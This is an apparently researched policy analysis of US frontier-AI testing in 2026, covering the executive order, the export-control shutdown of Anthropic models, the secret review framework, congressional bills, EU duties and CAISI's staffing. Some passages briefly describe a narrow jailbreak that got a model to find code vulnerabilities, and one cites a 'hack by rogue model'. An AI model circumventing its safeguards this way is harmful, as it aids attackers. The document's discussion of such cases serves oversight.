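Even Republicans sympathetic to this view seem to want something firmer. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Supporters of deregulation can back such a law without contradicting themselves, since it would bind the government rather than developers. The law would make the office harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to fund it each year.

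## The view that voluntary testing has become licensing

Some critics worry more about the government gaining control over the release of models, with no law to limit that control, than about it losing the ability to test them. They argue that the Trump administration's voluntary programme became de facto licensing in the summer of 2026, meaning that companies wait for approval before release even though no law requires it. If they are right, the administration repealed a duty to report on models and replaced it with something stricter and less predictable.

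### The executive order of 2 June

The fear of licensing predates the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning and, Lawfare reports, passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing. The signed version cut the government's preview of a new model from 90 days to 30. Even so, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

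Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

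The executive order's 30 days of government access come before the developer releases a model "to other trusted partners", but many reports got this timing wrong. The law firm memo by Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, for example, describes a framework for engagement before models' "public release". If a developer plans to give a model to some banks and utilities on 1 September, the government could have access from 2 August. The public might not get the model until November, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it to themselves. The law professor J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the government and a developer could restrict a model to themselves and these partners indefinitely.

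The order does not say what happens if officials dislike what they find during the 30 days. It sets a threshold for which models are covered but no safety standard they must meet before release. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

Two general provisions near the end of the order limit how much this disclaimer protects a company. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order by holding its model for 60 days. Still, the order contains no penalties and does not require companies to take part, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reasonably read it as a sign that the administration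 had little desire to regulate.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export control law, to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version of the same model sold to the public. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

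According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

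Anthropic's account is broadly consistent with that of five Democratic senators, although the company had just lost its best products and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. The senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the government cited an undisclosed concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". According to the senators, Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for eighteen days, and the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access began returning the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

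### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that the government had asked for the limited launch. OpenAI had also told officials which partners were involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

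The Anthropic ban could have been retaliation against one company, because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the treatment of GPT-5.6 as evidence of a policy for the whole industry. Two cases are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially as Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. But OpenAI had a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, so a grudge against Anthropic can't easily explain why the government held back OpenAI's model too.

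Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose which organisations to offer their strongest cyber models. Officials then became more involved in choosing who got new models early. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, reported that the administration had started deciding which companies could have access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

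### The secret framework

The order had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they met the deadline. On 4 August officials went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would share the details only with participating companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

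Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework asked developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. The framework was likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. People familiar with it said that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. American models with downloadable weights were exempt, although a developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it. A day later, the Daily Signal (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

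Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September the government produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

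On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its letter, the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, a cybersecurity law, and legal privileges that protect internal deliberations and advice.

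The government had to provide an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised it. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, with discussion between officials and government lawyers. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

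These messages are the critics' best public evidence because the description comes from the government. The government had begun clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and was still clearing them in September. But the messages concern early access, and the index does not mention approval for public release. The government also said it drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to it, so the companies may have proposed most or all of the partners.

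### Critics on the right

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, predicted when the order came out that it would create an involuntary approval system. By 26 June he thought his prediction had come true. His main complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. According to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each company against its own safety framework, so that officials would no longer judge individual models.

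Other critics on the right worry about competition. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes Kristian Stout, an expert on innovation policy, who approved of the order's rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could favour established companies. A large company can pay for staff with security clearances and learn from regular meetings what officials want, but a start-up that has never seen the framework cannot. Stout also feared that the process would give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

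The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raised a free speech concern before Trump signed the order. It argued that an official who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and later extend to what a model may say. The risk is more than remote, because the administration already had an order against "woke AI" and had told CAISI to test Chinese models for their political views. But no evidence has emerged that officials asked for changes to a model's political answers in exchange for its release.

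### Critics on the left

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he objects that one man controls the process without clear authority from Congress, and that this president has a record of punishing opponents. Without public rules, Conner writes, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democrats. It could also delay a model to help a rival company in which the president's family had invested.

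Conner presents these as hypothetical cases of what the process permits. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) later raised a more immediate problem for testing when he asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, even though developers have publicly credited it with finding more weaknesses than CAISI.

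The five Democratic senators wrote that if the government can cut off a model without notice, hospitals and foreign allies will hesitate to depend on American AI and may turn to Chinese models. Many Republicans would accept this argument. The senators noted that one Chinese AI company's shares roughly doubled after the ban on Anthropic's models, but this is weak evidence because the shares could have risen for many other reasons. Their argument about dependence is more persuasive, because customers that had built software on Fable 5 lost access to the model within hours through no fault of their own.

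The senators and Conner want Congress to write the rules, which several bills now attempt. Ball's proposal would also give the government a role, certifying auditors. Most of these critics, then, object to officials deciding case by case under unpublished rules, and a government could address that objection without giving up testing.

### The administration's defence

The administration's simplest answer is that testing is voluntary, as the order states. Heath's legal argument supports this. The order names no statute that would let the president require approval for new models, and Congress has not passed one. Heath expected the courts to block any such requirement that lacked a plausible legal basis. A developer that ignores the framework therefore doesn't break the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*,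 found no penalties for refusing but warned that a company might lose government contracts or the chance to become a trusted partner.

A limited launch can also be sensible. Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos Preview in April, and the government could argue that it asked OpenAI for the same precaution. The break-ins that developers disclosed in July made officials' concerns harder to dismiss.

But Heath's argument shows only that the order created no legal duty. The pressure on developers comes from export controls, which are based in statute and which the order didn't change. Conner calls the ban on Anthropic's models a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. That overstates the legal conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models. In practice, though, a company has to consider the order and export controls together.

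Some invented figures show why a company might wait. Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each day of delay to a launch. Waiting 12 days, as OpenAI did between its limited launch and the reported green light, would cost $120 million. If the developer launches anyway and the government shuts the model down for 18 days, it loses $180 million in sales and perhaps another $300 million from customers who leave for good, for a total of $480 million. The developer does better to wait if it thinks refusing to wait would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 25 percentage points. Few companies would have put the chance that high before 12 June, but executives have since told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, as Ramkumar reported.

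The defence of secrecy is weaker. Officials cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to the Daily Signal. There is a good case for hiding the benchmark, since a developer who knew the threshold could more easily build a model that scored just below it. But Neil Chilson, a critic at the free-market Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that this was no reason to "hide how the program works". The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

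Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but does not say the framework is classified. The government later relied on a national security exemption that covers only properly classified records, yet officials had gone through the framework with company staff in August. Even if those staff had security clearances, the companies that most need to know the rules could read them while their smaller competitors could not.

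The term "de facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, and probably the position of the three companies most likely to fall under the framework. It does not describe the American industry as a whole. Developers of open models were exempt in August, and there is no public evidence that Meta or SpaceX had to wait for approval.

### Whether the government acted on its testers' findings

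The ban on Anthropic's models shows that a government can stop a release without much testing capacity. An export control directive requires a legal power and an official willing to use it. Testers can help decide whether the danger justifies the ban, but there is little public evidence that they did so in June.

Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The government then acted on a narrower jailbreak that, as Anthropic understood it, someone had shared with officials. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban. Its testers may have confirmed that the jailbreak was dangerous, dismissed it and been overruled, or never been asked about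 it. CAISI hasn't published its assessments, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

The difference matters for judging capacity. If the testers confirmed the danger, the system worked, even if it treated Anthropic harshly. If nobody consulted them, the government had the skills it needed but didn't use them, and hiring more testers would not have helped.

Anthropic's central factual claim was also easy to test. Evaluators could have given the same code to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, Fable 5 without it, and GPT-5.5, then compared the flaws each found. If GPT-5.5 found the same ones, the jailbreak would have given an attacker little extra help with that task. Such a test should take a few days. The ban lasted eighteen days, but the testers weren't necessarily slow, because the two sides may have spent the time negotiating or changing the safeguards.

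### Whether the government could state a standard

Ball wrote that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Officials finished the framework five weeks later, and it may contain an answer. People who had seen or heard about the framework described a rule for deciding which models to review, but not one for deciding which models to release. In August, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

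Setting a standard for jailbreaks is hard, and more testing would solve only part of the problem. A rule against any jailbreak would ban every frontier model, since Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. A rule against universal jailbreaks is more practical, but Anthropic expects people to find those eventually too. A better standard might consider how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what other models already offer, how much effort it takes to find, and how quickly the company can detect its use and stop it. Testers can estimate all of these, but someone with political authority still has to decide how much risk is too much and tell developers before they launch.

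The government may have had a standard of this kind in June and kept it secret. If so, outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it equally. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could match what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The reason could be a difference between the models that only classified tests revealed, or the administration's opinion of the two companies.

The framework may nevertheless give the government more to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have a strong reason to submit their best models, and a 30-day preview would be much longer than the week or so that outside evaluators have often had. But the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI would still have to rely on its separate agreements to see such a model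 before release.

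## The view that testing should be set in law

Supporters of legislation argue that testing that depends on goodwill can fail under any administration. A president could close the testing office or turn voluntary tests into licensing, and a company could stop cooperating at any time. They want a statute to establish the office and its funding, and some also want legal duties on developers.

Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop points out, so it depends on each administration's support. Transformer reported several signs that this gives it little protection. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June CAISI had a peripheral role in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

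The break-ins that developers disclosed in July strengthened the case for legal duties on companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on AI law, said in August that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents without being required to.

This debate often conflates three proposals. The first would have Congress write CAISI into law without giving it any power over companies. The second would require developers to give testers access without letting anyone block a release. The third would let officials halt a model without requiring any tests, which is roughly what the export controls of June 2026 did.

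### A legal basis for CAISI

The narrowest bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would legally require CAISI to do much of what it already does. CAISI's director would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified tests, and publish a definition of the systems the centre covers, but would have no power to make or enforce rules.

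Some of the smaller provisions could matter a good deal. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026 this might have let CAISI give its views on Anthropic's models, though it would have had no veto. The centre could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help it compete for senior researchers. It could also share information with similar institutes abroad, such as UK AISI, but not with those in adversary countries.

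If a company gave the director information, no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This would reassure a developer that fears punishment for candour, but it might also limit what officials could do. If a developer told CAISI that its model could design a pathogen, the Commerce Department might need to find the same evidence elsewhere before restricting the model. The text does not make clear whether CAISI's own test results would count as information from the company.

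Under a law of this kind, officials could still ignore CAISI. Publishing assessments would be optional and the commerce secretary would appoint the director, so the administration could have stopped CAISI's publications in June even with the law in place. The centre would expire after five years. The bill authorises $20 million a year. Transformer reported that some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept the figure down. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that CAISI could then do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

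The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). MeriTalk reported that four senators from both parties had introduced another bill in February to write CAISI into law. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of that bill in 2024, but it never became law.

### A duty to give outside evaluators access

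A more ambitious plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that appeared on 2 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and have CAISI license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. A developer would need a licensed auditor if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million.

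The auditor would check twice a year whether the company was obeying the law and whether its safety measures were good enough. The company would have to give the auditor access to its unredacted records, staff and systems, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, noted that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill that also required independent audits. The federal draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. According to Transformer, most Democrats thought this went too far, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

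One result was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader framework. The bill would keep the licensed auditors but have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license them. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own published safety rules. Any developer of a frontier model would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

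The licensed auditors would also examine risks from models that a company uses only internally. This improves on tests tied to public release, because one of the models involved in Anthropic's break-ins was an unreleased research model.

Neither text would guarantee government testers access to a model. The right of access belongs to private auditors, and the FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI. The under secretary could read the auditor's full report and order an extra assessment, but CAISI would still need a company's agreement to test an unreleased model. The auditor would report at least every six months rather than with each release, with a supplementary report within seven days if it concluded that a new capability had invalidated an earlier finding.

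Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the FRONTIER Act better than an earlier proposal but still in need of critical changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee session on the bill in September. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

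### A power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

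The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, where it could see the information behind the order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

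This procedure would address several complaints about the June ban. In an order under the bill, the secretary would have to describe the danger, which Anthropic said the June letter did not do, and state what would end the restriction. But the ban lasted only eighteen days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it, and a developer could challenge such an order in court only on limited constitutional grounds. The testers might not have had much more influence either, because the secretary would need a technical assessment only before a final order, and only if the department had published methods for making one.

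The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it might still use them by citing a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals. The Center for American Progress would close this gap by requiring disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override no matter which legal authority the government uses.

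The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security, who would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

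A Politico report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) put the bill's threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported fines of up to $20 million per violation. A kill switch would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The bill would also need to be reconciled with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the commerce secretary's procedure exclusive.

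| Text | Legal basis for CAISI | Required access | Power to stop a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yes, for five years | None; agreements stay voluntary | None | Approved by House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, for three years | For licensed private auditors | None | Not introduced by July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | None | For private auditors | Commerce secretary | In House committee, September 2026 |
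| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None in the sponsors' summary | Homeland security secretary | Introduced July 2026 |

### The European Union's duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect these models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. It applies to American companies that offer models in the EU.

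The Act doesn't require developers to use outside testers. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the Act, agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often because the field has so few specialists. The code also doesn't give any government institute a right to test, since companies can use private firms. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

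The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or its source code, or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

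Enforcement powers can make voluntary testing harder. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own AI security institute, which is starting inside two existing agencies. One of them, the Federal Network Agency, helps enforce the AI Act. LawAI notes that developers may fear the agency could use information they share voluntarily to ask the Commission to act against them. It suggests that the institute give regulators only general findings about risks and keep developers' confidential information to itself.

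### Private auditors and an industry standards body

The White House has turned to private auditors without waiting for Congress. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a later meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

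The accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies should have auditors about three months after signing. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers another year after the first suitable auditor got its licence, so the largest developers could wait about 18 months. But a voluntary accord provides no power to fine a company that withholds records or to revoke a careless auditor's licence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, which would bring them closer to the bills.

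An audit is also a poor substitute for a capability test, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without finding out whether its model can hack into a bank.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an industry standards body. Developers know more about testing than most officials and could update a shared standard quickly. But they would be judging their own models as well as their rivals', and no company would want a standard that its best model fails.

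In other industries, self-regulatory bodies seem to work best when a government regulator backs them. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects their plants and shares its findings with them in confidence, while the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the power to shut a plant. American stockbrokers also have a self-regulatory body, but the law makes most firms join it and a federal agency supervises it. If companies could leave an AI standards body at will, it would have less influence over the developer that most needed oversight.

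### Objections to legislation

Licensed auditors might become too close to the companies they examine. Under both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor and would normally pay it, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors would also have few clients. If six developers met the FRONTIER Act's threshold and three auditors shared them equally, each auditor would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work.

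The bill tries to prevent this by making auditors prove their independence from the AI industry and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. The shield might attract auditors to a risky business, but it removes one reason for them to be careful. CAISI has no clients to lose, which is a good reason to fund government testers even if private auditors do most of the testing.

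Legislation may also become outdated quickly. Trahan herself said that "Congress is struggling to keep up" with the laboratories, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber capabilities would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months before the FRONTIER Act required its first assessments.

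The bill would leave the testing methods to auditors, who would have to explain how they would keep them current and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete. But the under secretary could only raise the bill's computing threshold, not lower it, so the law could miss dangerous models that developers had learned to train with less computing. The AI Security and Innovation Act handles this better, because the director would define the systems it covers by their capabilities and could update the definition.

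Expiry dates force Congress to revisit rules, but they can end a scheme before there is evidence that it works. The Great American AI Act's audit rules would have lapsed after three years, and the first audits were not due until the end of the first year.

Developers also worry about delay, but none of the four American texts requires approval before an ordinary release. Companies might find a known audit schedule easier to plan around than the unpublished process of summer 2026. The greater danger is that officials could threaten an emergency order to make companies wait, as they may already be doing by threatening export controls.

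A law requiring approval for every release could face a constitutional challenge. American courts are suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing something before any court has found it unlawful. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to allow an approval system for releases if it has enough procedural safeguards, though they favour such a system themselves. They think Congress would have to create it, because courts expect clear authorisation for a policy this important.

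The closest case they discuss is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

Giving CAISI a legal basis would not restrain anyone's speech, and giving auditors access would leave a company free to release its model. The emergency power is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the commerce secretary, but it would block most court challenges to a provisional order for up to 45 days. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a judge review the order within days.

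## How US testing capacity has changed, and why

Since January 2025, CAISI has signed testing agreements with three more developers and kept evaluating new models. It has also lost three directors, and in 2026 it had less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart. Whether deregulation is to blame depends on when each loss happened and who caused it.

### The job cuts of early 2025

In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running CHIPS Act semiconductor programmes. Axios described NIST's AI Safety Institute as "gutted", although the dismissals had not yet begun. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left earlier that month, and its staff were left out of an international AI summit in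 Paris.

Axios reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in March, about 15% of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and 31 elsewhere in the agency. None were technical staff, so this round of cuts apparently spared the people who test models.

The early alarm was still reasonable. Dean Ball had pointed out that virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, so dismissing all probationary employees would have nearly emptied it. Axios reported that NIST kept some CHIPS employees because it was still paying money to companies, but did not say why NIST spared the technical staff.

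The figure of 73 also leaves out people who quit. Machine learning specialists who read in February that their office was about to close may have taken other jobs before March, and the government was offering federal workers paid leave if they resigned. The institute may therefore have lost testers that spring without dismissing any. But the figure of 497 comes from a plan that NIST mostly did not carry out, so it is a poor measure of the damage.

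### Three departing directors

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted less than a week. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources. According to that account, Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic. One source added that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

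The Commerce Department gave a milder account. It told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in the process of joining. It had picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

These accounts don't conflict much. Most new federal employees are still completing paperwork in their first week, so Burns could have started work before finishing the process. The department also gave no reason for reversing its decision, so it did not contradict the Post's explanation. That explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the timing. Burns's qualifications can't have changed between Monday and Thursday, but more senior officials had probably learned about his last employer by then.

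If so, both poor coordination inside the administration and hostility to Anthropic contributed to Burns's removal. Ball called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal" and said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for the president declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). However, a Commerce official told Axios that the job was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director on 30 June, had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall, which suggests the department knew he was leaving. But when the department announced Fall's appointment in April, it called him "the next Director" and did not say the job was temporary.

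Fall may also have had reasons to leave early. The Daily Signal noted that his resignation followed the dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, the White House had recently announced a cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle without naming CAISI as part of it. A director might well resent being bypassed, but this is only circumstantial evidence of why he left.

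The department said in July that it expected to name a successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, according to ABC News, CAISI still had no permanent director, and Raman was running it alongside the rest of NIST.

The centre kept working through the turnover. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, twelve days after Burns's removal. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint tests of Kimi K3 three days after Fall resigned. Lacking a director probably does more harm to work that staff can't easily do themselves, such as arguing for a larger budget or persuading a well-paid researcher to join.

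### The budget figures

Reports variously put CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, $15 million or $28 million. Each figure is right for what it counts.

For 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to text accompanying the spending bill that Federal Budget IQ quotes. The $10 million is a maximum, so Congress did not guarantee CAISI the full amount.

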